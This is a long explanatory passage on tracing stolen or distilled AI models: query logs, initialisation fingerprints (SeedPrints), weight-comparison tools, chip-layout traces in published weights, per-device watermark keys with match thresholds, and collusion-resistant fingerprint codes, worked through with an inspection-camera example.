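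A model's owner can also use logs to trace an account to a person or company, which a mark alone can't do. DAWN identifies an account, but if that account belongs to a reseller, the owner still has to find the reseller's customer. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated requests.

Query logs don't show what a customer did with the answers. Anthropic inferred the purpose from the volume, repetition and narrow focus of the queries. That inference is reasonable, but a company testing Claude on a large scale might also send many similar queries. If a student model repeats wrong answers that the service gave to an account, that is direct evidence that someone trained the model on those answers.

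Outsiders also have to trust the company that keeps the logs. Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. Szyller and colleagues propose that the owner publish a hash of each account's list on a time-stamped public board and later give the list to a trusted judge. The owner then can't invent a list after seeing the rival's model. But unless customers signed their queries, the owner could still put one customer's images on another's list.

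The two kinds of evidence would work best together. The accounts in Anthropic's accusation averaged about 670 exchanges each, so if a service altered 0.5% of its answers, each account's list would have only about three altered answers. If the owner could use the logs to identify accounts that belonged together, it could combine their lists. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, would then have about 750 altered answers, more than enough for a test on a classifier. For a chatbot, the service would need an equivalent of a classifier's wrong class that honest users could tolerate. A match would also implicate every account in the group, so the combined test would not reveal whether the owner had included an innocent customer by mistake.

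## What weights reveal when no mark was planted

An owner who planted no marks and kept no query logs can still look for inherent traces in a stolen model. If the thief copied the file unchanged, the owner only has to compare the weights. Further training changes most of the weights, but some traces survive, including a few that date from before the original model was trained.

### Preferences that exist before training

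Before training a network, a developer fills it with random weights. This step is called initialisation, and a number called a seed determines which weights the software produces.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that an untrained language model favours some tokens, which are words or parts of words, over others. They gave an untrained model 10,000 random strings of tokens and recorded which token it predicted after each. About a fifth of the tokens accounted for the predictions on 80% of the strings. A model initialised with a different random seed favoured different tokens.

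Training replaces most of these preferences, but faint remnants persist. SeedPrints tests whether a suspect model has the same remnants as the original:

1. The owner feeds both models the same random inputs. These are lists of random numbers in place of real words, so neither model can have memorised them.
2. For each model, the owner finds the tokens with the lowest average scores, then keeps those that are on both lists.
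3. For each of these tokens, the owner ranks the inputs by how strongly the original model favours the token over the others. The owner does the same for the suspect model and measures how well the two rankings agree.
4. The owner compares the agreement across all the tokens with the agreement between sets of pure random numbers. If chance would produce such strong agreement less than 1% of the time, the test classes the models as related.

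The measure in the third step is Kendall's tau, which is based on whether both models put each pair of inputs in the same order. Suppose the original model gives a token probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40 on four inputs, and the suspect gives it 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The order matches for five of the six pairs and differs for one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For unrelated models, tau should average zero.

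Tong and colleagues measured correlations of only about 0.006 between trained models and their untrained starting points. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone typically moves one token's correlation (tau) by about 0.007, so a value of 0.006 on a single token could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 independent tokens would reduce the chance variation to about 0.0007, making 0.006 hard to attribute to chance. However, the tokens are not fully independent, because raising one token's relative probability lowers the others', so the test needs to be checked on models of known origin.

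### Testing SeedPrints on known relatives

Tong and colleagues trained small language models from four seeds on the same text in the same order. They compared each trained model with its own starting point and with a starting point from another seed. The test got all eight comparisons right. When the test used the models' logits, the probability of a chance match for the true relatives was between 0.1% and 0.7%, not far below the 1% limit. It was usually much lower when the test used the final hidden state, the numbers from which a model computes its logits.

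SeedPrints still recognised a model after it was trained further on computer code, which differs greatly from the web text it had learned first. Four older methods that compare weights or internal values did not. One of them also gave two unrelated models a similarity of 0.95 after both had trained on children's stories, apparently because it was measuring their training data more than their origin.

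SeedPrints also recognised five published descendants of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Their developers had trained them on a further 5 million to 500 billion tokens. The two with the most further training gave the weakest results, though both passed.

The largest test used 58 models and six kinds of alteration, including fine-tuning, rounding the weights and merging models. SeedPrints scored an area under the curve of 0.992, meaning that a randomly chosen descendant would look more closely related to the original model than a randomly chosen unrelated model would about 99% of the time. Two older methods scored 0.995 and 0.994. SeedPrints therefore has little advantage in ordinary cases, and the main reason to use it is that it also works on models early in training or after a drastic change of data.

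SeedPrints scored perfectly on the test's distillation cases, but this shouldn't reassure the maker of an inspection camera. Tong and colleagues define an unrelated model as one trained without the source's weights. That definition would include a student that a thief distils from the camera's model starting with fresh random weights. Such a student doesn't inherit the original model's starting point, which is what SeedPrints detects.

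A shared seed can also produce a false match. Developers often pick the same few numbers, such as 42. If two companies initialise the same architecture with the same seed and software, they may start from identical weights, and the test could class their models as related even though neither company copied anything. Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status.

### Comparing trained weights

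In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a tool that mainly examines what training put into a model's weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes how the kit compares two transformers in two stages.

The first stage compares the models' architectures without loading any weights, and treats two models with identical specifications as related. This is quick but risky, because independent developers often use the same design. A camera maker that wants evidence of copying should run the second stage whatever the result of the first.

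The second stage computes five signals from the weights:

- the geometric relationships between the embeddings of different tokens
- the sizes of those embeddings, which reflect how often each token occurred in training
- the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes
- the way a measure of the weights' energy rises and falls from layer to layer
- the similarity of individual weights in a sample of matching layers

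The last signal is close to zero for independently trained models. The kit combines the five signals into a score from 0 to 1, leaving out any it can't compute, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers. It doesn't compare how the models divide text into tokens, since unrelated developers often use the same scheme.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones, counting a score of at least 0.70 as a match. The kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair, so it found 94.6% of the related pairs, and 98.1% of its matches were correct. It found every model that had only gone through fine-tuning, rounding or similar changes. Help Net Security attributes all four errors to extreme changes of architecture, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four, but that can't explain the wrong match, because neither model was derived from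 the other.

One error in 56 is a false-match rate of about 1.8%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be almost 10%. The kit can also search a database of about 150 base models for a suspect's parent. At 1.8%, a search among 150 unrelated models would produce two or three false matches. The true number is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately included misleading pairs in its test, but an owner should still treat a match from such a search as a lead to investigate.

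### Two models with the same parent

Even a correct match doesn't show theft, because companies often build on one another's published models. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) studies Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which are publicly documented as containing weights from Alibaba's Qwen models.

This matters for the maker of the inspection camera, because developers often train a classifier by fine-tuning a public model. If the maker and its rival both started from the same public model, their classifiers could match on several of these signals. The maker would have to subtract the public model's weights from both classifiers and compare what remains. If the rival's changes closely follow the maker's, the shared public model no longer adequately explains the match.

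SeedPrints and the kit were also built for language models. An image classifier with five classes has only five logits to rank, far too few for a signal as weak as the one Tong and colleagues measured. The hidden state has more numbers and might work better, but it needs testing on image classifiers.

### How a chip affects the starting weights

In some models, the starting weights also reveal the type of chip that generated them. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reported that six models from four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group) matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporting those chips to China requires a US licence. DePue used only the weights that the companies had published.

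DePue's method depends on how a GPU fills a large table with random numbers. The PyTorch software divides the job among many workers, called threads, that run at the same time. Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97; with 40, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The seed determines the numbers each worker produces, so the first worker's second number is the same in both tables but appears at position 49 in one and position 41 in the other. Anyone who knows the seed can calculate that number and see which position it occupies.

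The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, each unit runs 2,048 threads when the table is large. If the pattern in the simplified example holds at full size, the first worker's second number would land in these places:

| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Workers | Position of the second number |
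|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | 270,337 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | 303,105 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | 311,297 |

Training changes some weights more than others. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, including some tokens that never occur in the training text. Training may never adjust the rows for those missing tokens, so they can keep their starting values. Many other weights still statistically resemble their starting values, but less closely.

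DePue didn't know the seeds in advance, so he searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested the results on weights he had left out of the search. With so many attempts, some combination will fit fairly well by chance. Unemployment Labs expected the best chance match to be about 8 standard deviations above the average, which is slightly cautious, since the normal distribution gives about 7.3 for six trillion independent attempts. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, which effectively rules out coincidence.

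### Checking the match on real chips

DePue also ran PyTorch on physical GPUs, and a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 were highly correlated with the chip's output, and training had partly changed the remaining eight, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a report on the Russian news site iXBT.

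As a control, DePue used an older H100, which reproduced all 57,344 surviving values he tested from DeepSeek-V3, whose developer had disclosed using H800s. He recovered the same seed from both DeepSeek models, but neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and the values no longer matched when he changed the seed by one. He also rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

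The method agreed with the developers' public statements for all 24 models whose hardware was known. That is a good record, but a method with an error rate of about 12% could still achieve it, and the comparison is only as reliable as the developers' statements. The bit-for-bit matches are stronger evidence, because it is very hard to see how a different layout would produce them.

### What else could explain the pattern

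Another manufacturer's chip can produce the same layout. AMD's MI300X normally has 304 processing units, but DePue restricted one to 148 and then 152 units and obtained both Blackwell patterns. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he could tell the manufacturers apart because their chips calculate some values slightly differently. Of the 377 surviving values where the chips' results differed, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't make this distinction for the other five models. Kasanmascheff reports his view that AMD is unlikely, since a developer would have had to set up every chip in a cluster in the same odd way.

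The pattern shows only where the starting weights came from. A developer could generate them on one chip and train the model on another, or build a new model on an old one, in which case the new model could inherit the old one's pattern. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has mostly Hopper-era weights but a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

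DePue's estimates of how many chips each company used are therefore much weaker evidence than the matches. They assume that the same chips generated the starting weights and did the training. Published versions of the estimates also differ. For Kimi K3, Unemployment Labs gives 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs, while *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 4,500.

The pattern also does not show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access. In July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. The starting weights would look the same in either case. Financial Express notes that Chinese companies are known to remotely use data centres in countries such as Malaysia. DePue therefore does not claim that anyone broke export rules.

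A developer who knows about the method can probably defeat the most exact part of it. The rows for unused tokens hardly matter to the model's performance, so the developer could overwrite them with new random numbers, or plant false evidence by using numbers calculated for a different chip. Removing the fainter resemblance in the other weights would be harder. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reported in February 2026 that a US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before its next release. DePue nevertheless found the pattern in both V4 models that DeepSeek released in April, but not in the later V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed the pattern or changed its software, or training may have erased it.

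### Replication and the companies' responses

According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results, but he hasn't named them. Anonymous checks by researchers at two competitors of the Chinese companies can't replace a published replication. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code covered five sets of weights and omitted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

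The tests should be fairly easy to repeat, because the weights are public and anyone can rent the chips. This makes the main results more credible than most unreplicated claims. The evidence is better for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which DePue tested on physical Blackwell chips, than for the other four models.

The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the companies named in the analysis. When Reuters reported similar allegations about DeepSeek in February, Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond.

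### Ten thousand copies with the same history

The physical tests succeeded because one B300 produces the same starting values as another, so DePue could rent or borrow any chip of the right type to check a model made elsewhere. For the same reason, the values can't identify the individual chip, whereas timing a running GPU sometimes can.

In the inspection camera case, SeedPrints might show that the rival's model descends from the maker's classifier, and DePue's method might show what kind of GPU created the original. Neither could show which camera the model came from, because all 10,000 copies are identical and would give the same results even on a more sensitive test.

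The copies can become distinguishable if they change after the maker trains the original. Suppose the maker shipped 6,000 cameras with one version of the classifier and 4,000 with an updated version. If the rival's weights are clearly closer to the updated version, the maker can focus on those 4,000 cameras, as long as the first 6,000 never received the update.

Cameras that keep learning from the castings in their own factories would differ much more. Here are four weights from the shipped model, from two cameras a few months later, and from a stolen copy that the thief has trained a little further:

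| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Camera A | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Camera B | 0.49 | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Stolen copy | 0.52 | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The stolen copy differs from camera A in one weight, by 0.01, and from camera B in all four, so camera A is the more likely source. With millions of weights, the comparison could be very precise, but two cameras on the same production line might learn nearly the same things.

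For this comparison, the maker needs to know each camera's weights from around the time of the theft. A model with 3.5 million weights takes up about 14 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so one copy from each of 10,000 cameras would take up about 140 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. But customers may object to sending the maker weights that contain information about their castings. The maker could instead inspect suspected cameras after the theft, since they would still have some of their earlier changes. Neither approach works for a student that the thief distilled into fresh weights, or for cameras whose classifiers never change after they leave the factory.

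## How strong a match must be before a device is named

PUF-Logit's last step picks the registered key that differs from the recovered string in the fewest bits. As with FedTracker's scores, some key is always the closest, so the maker will name a camera whatever model it tests. Suppose a rival trained its own five-class classifier on its own castings, and the maker recovers the string 00110 from it. In the earlier registry of three cameras, that string differs from camera A's key (10110) in one bit, from camera B's in three and from camera C's in four, so the maker would wrongly name camera A as the source.

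To avoid this, the maker must set a threshold, the largest number of wrong bits it will accept, and answer "no match" when every key has more wrong bits than that. Lyu and colleagues set no threshold in either of their papers on PUF-Logit. They also report no test on a model unrelated to any enrolled device.

Researchers who mark AI-generated pictures already use such a rule. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) give each user a copy of an image generator that hides the user's own 48-bit signature in every picture. To trace a picture, they compare its hidden bits with all the signatures and name the user with the most matching bits, but only if the number of matches reaches a threshold. Otherwise they conclude that none of the copies made the picture. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) applies the same rule to a different image mark.

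### The chance of an accidental match

Suppose that an unrelated model yields bits as random as coin tosses. It should then disagree with any given key in about half the positions, but it will occasionally come close. For a key of n bits, the chance of at most t wrong bits is:

p = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, for i from 0 to t

With 50 bits and t = 5, about 2.4 million of the roughly 1.1 quadrillion possible strings are close enough to a given key, so p is about 2 in a billion.

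An unrelated model can match any of the M keys in the registry. The chance of at least one match can't be more than the sum of the separate chances, so:

false accusation rate ≤ M × p

For 10,000 cameras, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If the maker accepts ten wrong bits instead of five, it rises to about 12%.

A strict threshold has a cost, because a genuine copy also has some wrong bits. If each bit has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a genuine copy has more than five wrong bits out of 50 about 4% of the time. The maker would then answer "no match" to a stolen model. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) calculates both kinds of error in this way for an ownership mark. For the maker's 10,000 cameras, they are:

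| Key length | Wrong bits accepted | Unrelated model matches some camera (at most) | Genuine copy matches no camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 5 | 0.002% | 4% |
| 50 bits | 7 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50 bits | 10 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 128 bits | 20 | 4 in a trillion | 0.0002% |

A longer key reduces both errors at once. With 50 bits, a genuine copy has two or three wrong bits on average and an unrelated model has 25. With 128 bits the averages are about six and 64, which leaves much more room for a threshold between them.

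The last column is probably optimistic for PUF-Logit, because some students seem to inherit the mark much less well than others. When Lyu and colleagues tested an encoder at the weakest setting, the decoder got 23% of the bits wrong. If those errors were independent and the registry held 20 random 50-bit keys, the closest key should have been wrong for about 5% of students, but it was wrong for 25%. The keys don't seem to have been unusually similar, since the wrongly chosen ones differed from the right ones in about half their bits. The errors were more likely concentrated in some students. A maker should therefore measure how often real students exceed the threshold rather than rely on an average bit error rate.

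### Thresholds for larger registries

The bound rises in proportion to the number of cameras, so a larger registry needs a stricter threshold. To allow no more than one false match per million unmarked pictures, Fernandez and colleagues required 41 of 48 bits to match for a single user and 44 for 1,000 users.

The strict threshold worked well in their tests, which used 100 pictures from each of 1,000 marked generators. They added signatures for imaginary users to bring the total to 100,000 users, and still identified the right one for 98% of unmodified pictures. The rate fell to 40% for pictures that they had cropped, brightened and compressed, but they never named the wrong user. An owner should be willing to miss some traces to avoid false ones, since a missed trace leaves it no worse off than before, while a false one could drive away an honest customer.

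A threshold designed for an ownership mark is far too lenient for tracing. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021) requires 44 matching bits out of 64, which an unmarked model should reach less than 0.3% of the time. That is reasonable when the owner is checking for one known mark. But if the maker compared an unrelated model with 10,000 device marks at the same threshold, about 18 of them would match by chance.

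The keys also have to differ from each other in enough bits. Among 10,000 random 50-bit keys, about 600 pairs should differ in ten bits or fewer, so a string could lie within five bits of both keys in such a pair. As with duplicates, the maker should replace one key in each of these pairs before shipping the cameras.

### Keys that are too short

No threshold can make up for a key that is too short. If a registry holds the 256 different keys that a 10-bit PUF might offer, an unrelated model with random bits has a 25% chance of exactly matching one of them. Allowing one wrong bit would raise this to about 96% if the keys are spread at random.

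The inspection camera has a similar problem. With three bits in each of its five logits, the keys for 10,000 cameras use 10,000 of the 32,768 possible strings, so an unrelated model would exactly match one camera's key 31% of the time. Packing 50 bits into five logits is probably impractical, so a maker of five-class cameras should look for a mark that can carry more bits.

### Why the bits may not be random

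These calculations treat the bits from an unrelated model as coin tosses, which may be wrong. Fernandez and colleagues tested this on unmarked pictures and found that one of the 48 bits was a 1 about 95% of the time. They adjusted their software to even out the bits, but one bit was still a 1 in 68% of pictures. In a simulation with truly random bits, the highest figure was 52%.

Classifiers could have a similar bias. Suppose 90% of the castings in the maker's training data were sound, while honest rivals trained on equal numbers of each class. The rivals' models would tend to give a lower logit for "sound" than the maker's model does, and higher logits for the flaws. PUF-Logit reads a lowered logit as a 1 and a raised one as a 0, so after subtracting its own logits, the maker would recover the key 10000 from nearly all the rivals' models. If a customer's camera had that key, the maker would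 repeatedly accuse that customer.

The maker gets partial protection against false matches by drawing its keys at random. A predictable string is then no more likely to match a key than a random string is, so the bound holds on average over all the registries the maker might have drawn. But the maker has only one registry, and if a key in it happens to lie close to the string that honest rivals tend to produce, the same false match will recur.

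PUF responses may lack even this protection, because a given bit can be 1 on most chips. If biases in the chips and in the unrelated models together make each bit match 60% of the time, the bound for 10,000 cameras, 50 bits and t = 5 rises from 0.002% to about 2.7%. *ActiveMark* (2025) and *Spread them Apart* (2025) use formulas that allow the chance of a matching bit to differ from one half. In *ActiveMark*, it is the chance that an unmarked model produces the right bit, so the owner can set the threshold based on how such models behave.

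PUF-Logit's decoder could create another bias, because Lyu and colleagues appear to train it on the same keys that they later search. With only 20 keys of 50 bits each, a neural network could learn to turn almost any input into one of those keys, so an unrelated model might match an enrolled camera perfectly. The maker can avoid this by training the decoder on random keys drawn from all possible strings, or by reading the sign of each offset directly.

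### Control models

The maker can find such problems by testing models that should produce no match. One kind of control is an independently trained model, which *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) defines as one trained from scratch without any access to the owner's model. These controls should do the same job as the suspect. Some should also have learned from similar data, because *Holmes* (2025) explains that a method called dataset inference easily mistakes an independently trained model for a stolen one when the two models' training data are similar. Two foundries that cast the same part might well have similar photographs.

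Controls that are too different from the owner's model make a method look better than it is. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compared a very simple test with methods that look for inherent traces in image classifiers. The test shows the suspect model images that the owner's model gets wrong and checks whether it makes the same mistakes. It did about as well as far more complicated methods, partly because many of the unrelated models in the standard benchmarks were easy to tell apart from the stolen ones.

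Godinot and colleagues also found that students are much harder to recognise than direct copies. They set each threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models. All six methods then recognised every unmodified copy, but only 7% to 59% of the students trained on the top answers of the owner's model. A maker that loosened its threshold to catch more students would also flag more unrelated models.

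PUF-Logit also needs tests on students of unmarked teachers. Such a student learns nearly everything a thief's student would learn from a camera, including the typical mistakes of the maker's model, but not the offsets. If the procedure names a camera for this student, something other than the mark caused the match. An independently trained model is a weaker test because it differs from the unmarked teacher in many other ways.

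A third test would need no new training. Lyu and colleagues could take the students they have already distilled from marked teachers, delete the correct key from the registry before each search, and count how often the procedure still finds a match. The right answer would always be "no match". In practice, the correct key could be missing if the maker forgot to enrol a camera or lost its entry.

### No errors in 100 trials

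The 100 successes out of 100 in the February tests of PUF-Logit still leave room for a true failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of such a run would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. At a rate of 5%, it would be only 0.6%. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 100 trials, this is 2.95%. To bring it down to one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 trials without an error. To confirm a rate of 2 in 100,000 by testing alone, they would need about 150,000.

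Lyu and colleagues had only 20 separate 50-bit keys, all from one chip, so their data can't support the September paper's claim that a frame error rate of 0% means tracing a student to its source "with absolute certainty". If each key produced one success, the upper limit on the frame error rate would be about 14%. Distilling more students with the same 20 keys would give better evidence about distillation but none about other keys.

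The small registry also helped. Suppose 15 of the 50 recovered bits are wrong. If the registry holds 19 other random keys, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of them matches the recovered bits as well as the correct key does. If it holds 9,999 others, about 33 of them should match that well.

All these trials began with a student of an enrolled device, so they measure how often the procedure finds the right camera but not how often it would wrongly name a customer's device as the source of an unrelated model.

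Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, are more cautious when a test finds no false matches. They train a language model to prefer certain sentence structures when it answers questions on one subject, such as mathematics. To check a suspect model for this mark, they ask it 100 new questions and count the answers whose conclusions have one of the structures. An unmarked model gave no such answers in 100, so they took the upper limit for its true rate, 2.95%, and set a threshold that a model with that rate would exceed at most once in 1,000 tests. A suspect has to give more than 22 such answers. One student model gave 57, although only 5% of its training examples were about mathematics.

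Even this threshold needs more testing, because the researchers checked it on only three unmarked models. None passed, but by the same formula, up to 63% of unmarked models could still pass. The calculation gives stronger evidence than this test if other unmarked models use the structures as rarely as these three.

### A rare match and the probability of innocence

The false accusation rate is the chance that an unrelated model will match some camera. It differs from the chance that a match is false, which also depends on how many of the models the maker tests are stolen.

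Suppose the maker examines 100 rival products over several years, of which five are copies from its cameras and 95 are unrelated. If it accepts up to ten wrong bits out of 50, it should trace all five copies. With that limit, each unrelated model has only about a 12% chance of matching a camera, but there are 95 of them, so about 11 will match. About two-thirds of the maker's accusations would then be false. If it accepts no more than five wrong bits, about one accusation in 2,400 would be false.

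The maker can also overestimate the strength of a match when it knows that a model is stolen. Suppose an ownership mark proves that the rival's model came from one of the 10,000 cameras. With no other evidence, the maker picks one camera at random, tests only its key with a limit of ten wrong bits, and finds a match. The chance of an accidental match with any one key is about 12 in a million, so the maker might think that the camera is almost certainly the source.

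But before the test, that camera had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the source. If the maker tested every camera, it would expect one match from the true source and an average of 0.12 matches from the other cameras. A randomly chosen camera that matches therefore has about an 11% chance of not being the source (0.12 divided by 1.12), which is about 9,000 times higher than 12 in a million.

Other evidence can greatly change the chance that a match is false. If service records had already narrowed the source to ten equally likely cameras, a match with one of them would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being false.

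These figures cover only accidental matches. If a technician swapped the registry entries of two cameras, the recovered string could match the wrong customer perfectly. If even one camera in 1,000 had the wrong entry, a false accusation would be far more likely to come from a record error than from a chance match, which has odds of a few in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, the maker would prevent more false accusations by checking its records than by adding bits to its keys.

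### Searching the registry or testing one suspect

A maker that already suspects a particular camera can accept more wrong bits than one that searches the whole registry. With 50-bit keys and a limit of 13 wrong bits, an unrelated model has about a 0.05% chance of matching one chosen camera. In a search of 10,000 cameras with the same limit, it would match about five on average.

The maker has to choose the suspect before it reads the mark. If it instead searches the registry for a match and reports the result as though it had tested only that camera, it understates the risk of an accidental match by a factor of up to 10,000. As a safeguard, an employee who hasn't seen the recovered string could first list the suspects, using service records or reports of missing cameras.

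Searching the whole registry can also strengthen the evidence, because it rules out other cameras. Suppose again that the stolen model certainly came from one of the 10,000 cameras, and that the maker searches them all with a limit of ten wrong bits. If exactly one camera matches, it is the wrong camera only if it matched by accident and the true source failed to match. With independent bit errors at a rate of 5%, the chance that both happened is about 4 in a million. If the maker had instead picked one camera at random and tested it alone, a match would have an 11% chance of being wrong.

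That conclusion depends on the mark still being readable. If a thief scrambles the offsets, the true source is no more likely to match than any other camera, and the search has up to a 12% chance of naming the wrong one. The risk is the same if the source is missing from the registry or the model is unrelated. The maker should therefore test for the ownership mark before searching, and should use the stricter limit of five wrong bits unless it has good reason to believe the device mark is intact.

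## When several devices' copies are combined

The false accusation rates calculated so far assume that a stolen model came from a single camera. A thief with two cameras has two differently marked copies of the model, and can blur both device marks by averaging the copies' weights or by training a student model on the average of their outputs. This is called collusion, even when one person bought both cameras.

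The averaged model should classify castings about as well as either original, since the copies differ only slightly. It also keeps any ownership mark, which is the same in both copies, but it may not keep the device marks, which differ.

### Averaging two ten-bit keys

Suppose cameras A and B have the keys below, and the mark represents each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1. Camera C belongs to a customer who was not involved in the theft.

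| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Camera B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Camera C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mark keeps its full strength in the four positions where A's and B's keys match. In the other six, +1 and −1 cancel, and small random errors determine which bit the maker reads. The recovered string differs from A's and B's keys in three bits each, but from C's in only one. A search for the nearest key therefore identifies camera C, even though any two of the three keys differ in at least four bits.

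Longer keys help less than one might expect. With random 50-bit keys, the recovered string typically differs from each guilty camera's key in 12 or 13 bits. Among 10,000 cameras, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one innocent camera's key would match the string as closely as both guilty cameras' keys, or more closely. If the maker accused only cameras whose keys differed from the string in five bits or fewer, it would avoid nearly all of these false accusations but identify a guilty camera only about 1.4% of the time.

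The maker could instead treat the cancelled positions as unreadable and compare only the rest. That works if the thief averages the copies, but mixing them another way might leave a clear bit in every position. The maker therefore needs a code that works however the thief mixes them.

### The marking assumption

Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied the same problem for software, documents, music and video. Colluders can compare their copies, find where they differ and alter the mark there. Boneh and Shaw assume that colluders can't change a position where all their copies have the same bit, because they can't tell that it belongs to the mark. This is called the marking assumption.

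In the example, the thief has to leave positions 1, 2, 4 and 6 alone but can set the other six at will. That gives 64 possible strings, including the one that points to camera C.

No code can guarantee that the owner will find every colluder. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) points out that a group can release one member's copy unchanged, and that copy contains no evidence against the others. The usual aim is to identify at least one guilty device without accusing an innocent one.

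### How a Tardos code works

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, achieved this with codes whose length is roughly the square root of the length that Boneh and Shaw needed. An improved version by Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, works as follows:

1. For each position in the code, the owner picks a secret bias p between 0 and 1. The method favours values near the two ends.
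2. For each device, the owner sets the bit in that position to 1 with probability p, and otherwise to 0.
3. When a suspicious copy turns up, the owner reads its bits and compares them with every device's code. A device gains points wherever its bit matches and loses points wherever it doesn't.
4. The owner adds up each device's points and accuses every device whose total exceeds a threshold.

The points depend on the bias:

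| | Copy has 1 | Copy has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Device has 1 | +√((1 − p)/p) | −√((1 − p)/p) |
| Device has 0 | −√(p/(1 − p)) | +√(p/(1 − p)) |

With p = 0.9, a device gains 0.33 points for sharing a common 1 with the copy and 3 points for sharing a rare 0. An innocent device's points average zero. If the copy has a 1, for example, the device gains 0.33 nine times in ten and loses 3 one time in ten. Over ℓ positions, an innocent device's total has a standard deviation of √ℓ.

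The colluders' totals rise because of the marking assumption, which says they can't change a bit where their copies agree. At those positions they gain on average. Where their bits differ, their gains and losses cancel on average over the possible biases, whichever bit they choose. Together they gain about 2/π, or 0.64, points per position, so over a code of length ℓ, each of c colluders averages about 0.64ℓ/c. For that to stand out against the random variation in a total, about √ℓ, the code's length has to grow with the square of the number of colluders.

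### The length of the code

The original code has 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ bits, where ε is the chance of accusing any given innocent device and the brackets mean rounding up. For two colluders (c = 2) and an ε of one in a billion, ln(1/ε) is 20.7, so the code is 100 × 4 × 21 = 8,400 bits long, or 168 times as long as a 50-bit device key. Among 10,000 cameras, the chance of accusing at least one innocent camera would be at most one in 100,000.

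Laarhoven and de Weger later showed that shorter codes are enough. They reduced the multiplier from 100 to 23.79, which gives about 1,970 bits if the chance of missing the colluders must also be one in a billion. An owner willing to miss half of all coalitions needs a multiplier of only 10.89, or 903 bits. That is still 18 times the length of a 50-bit key, and the code length rises to about 5,640 bits for five colluders.

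A 50-bit Tardos code would be almost useless. Two colluders would score about 16 points each on average, while innocent cameras' scores would have a standard deviation of about 7. More than 100 of the 10,000 innocent cameras should score at least as high as an average colluder.

### DeepMarks: codes for averaged copies

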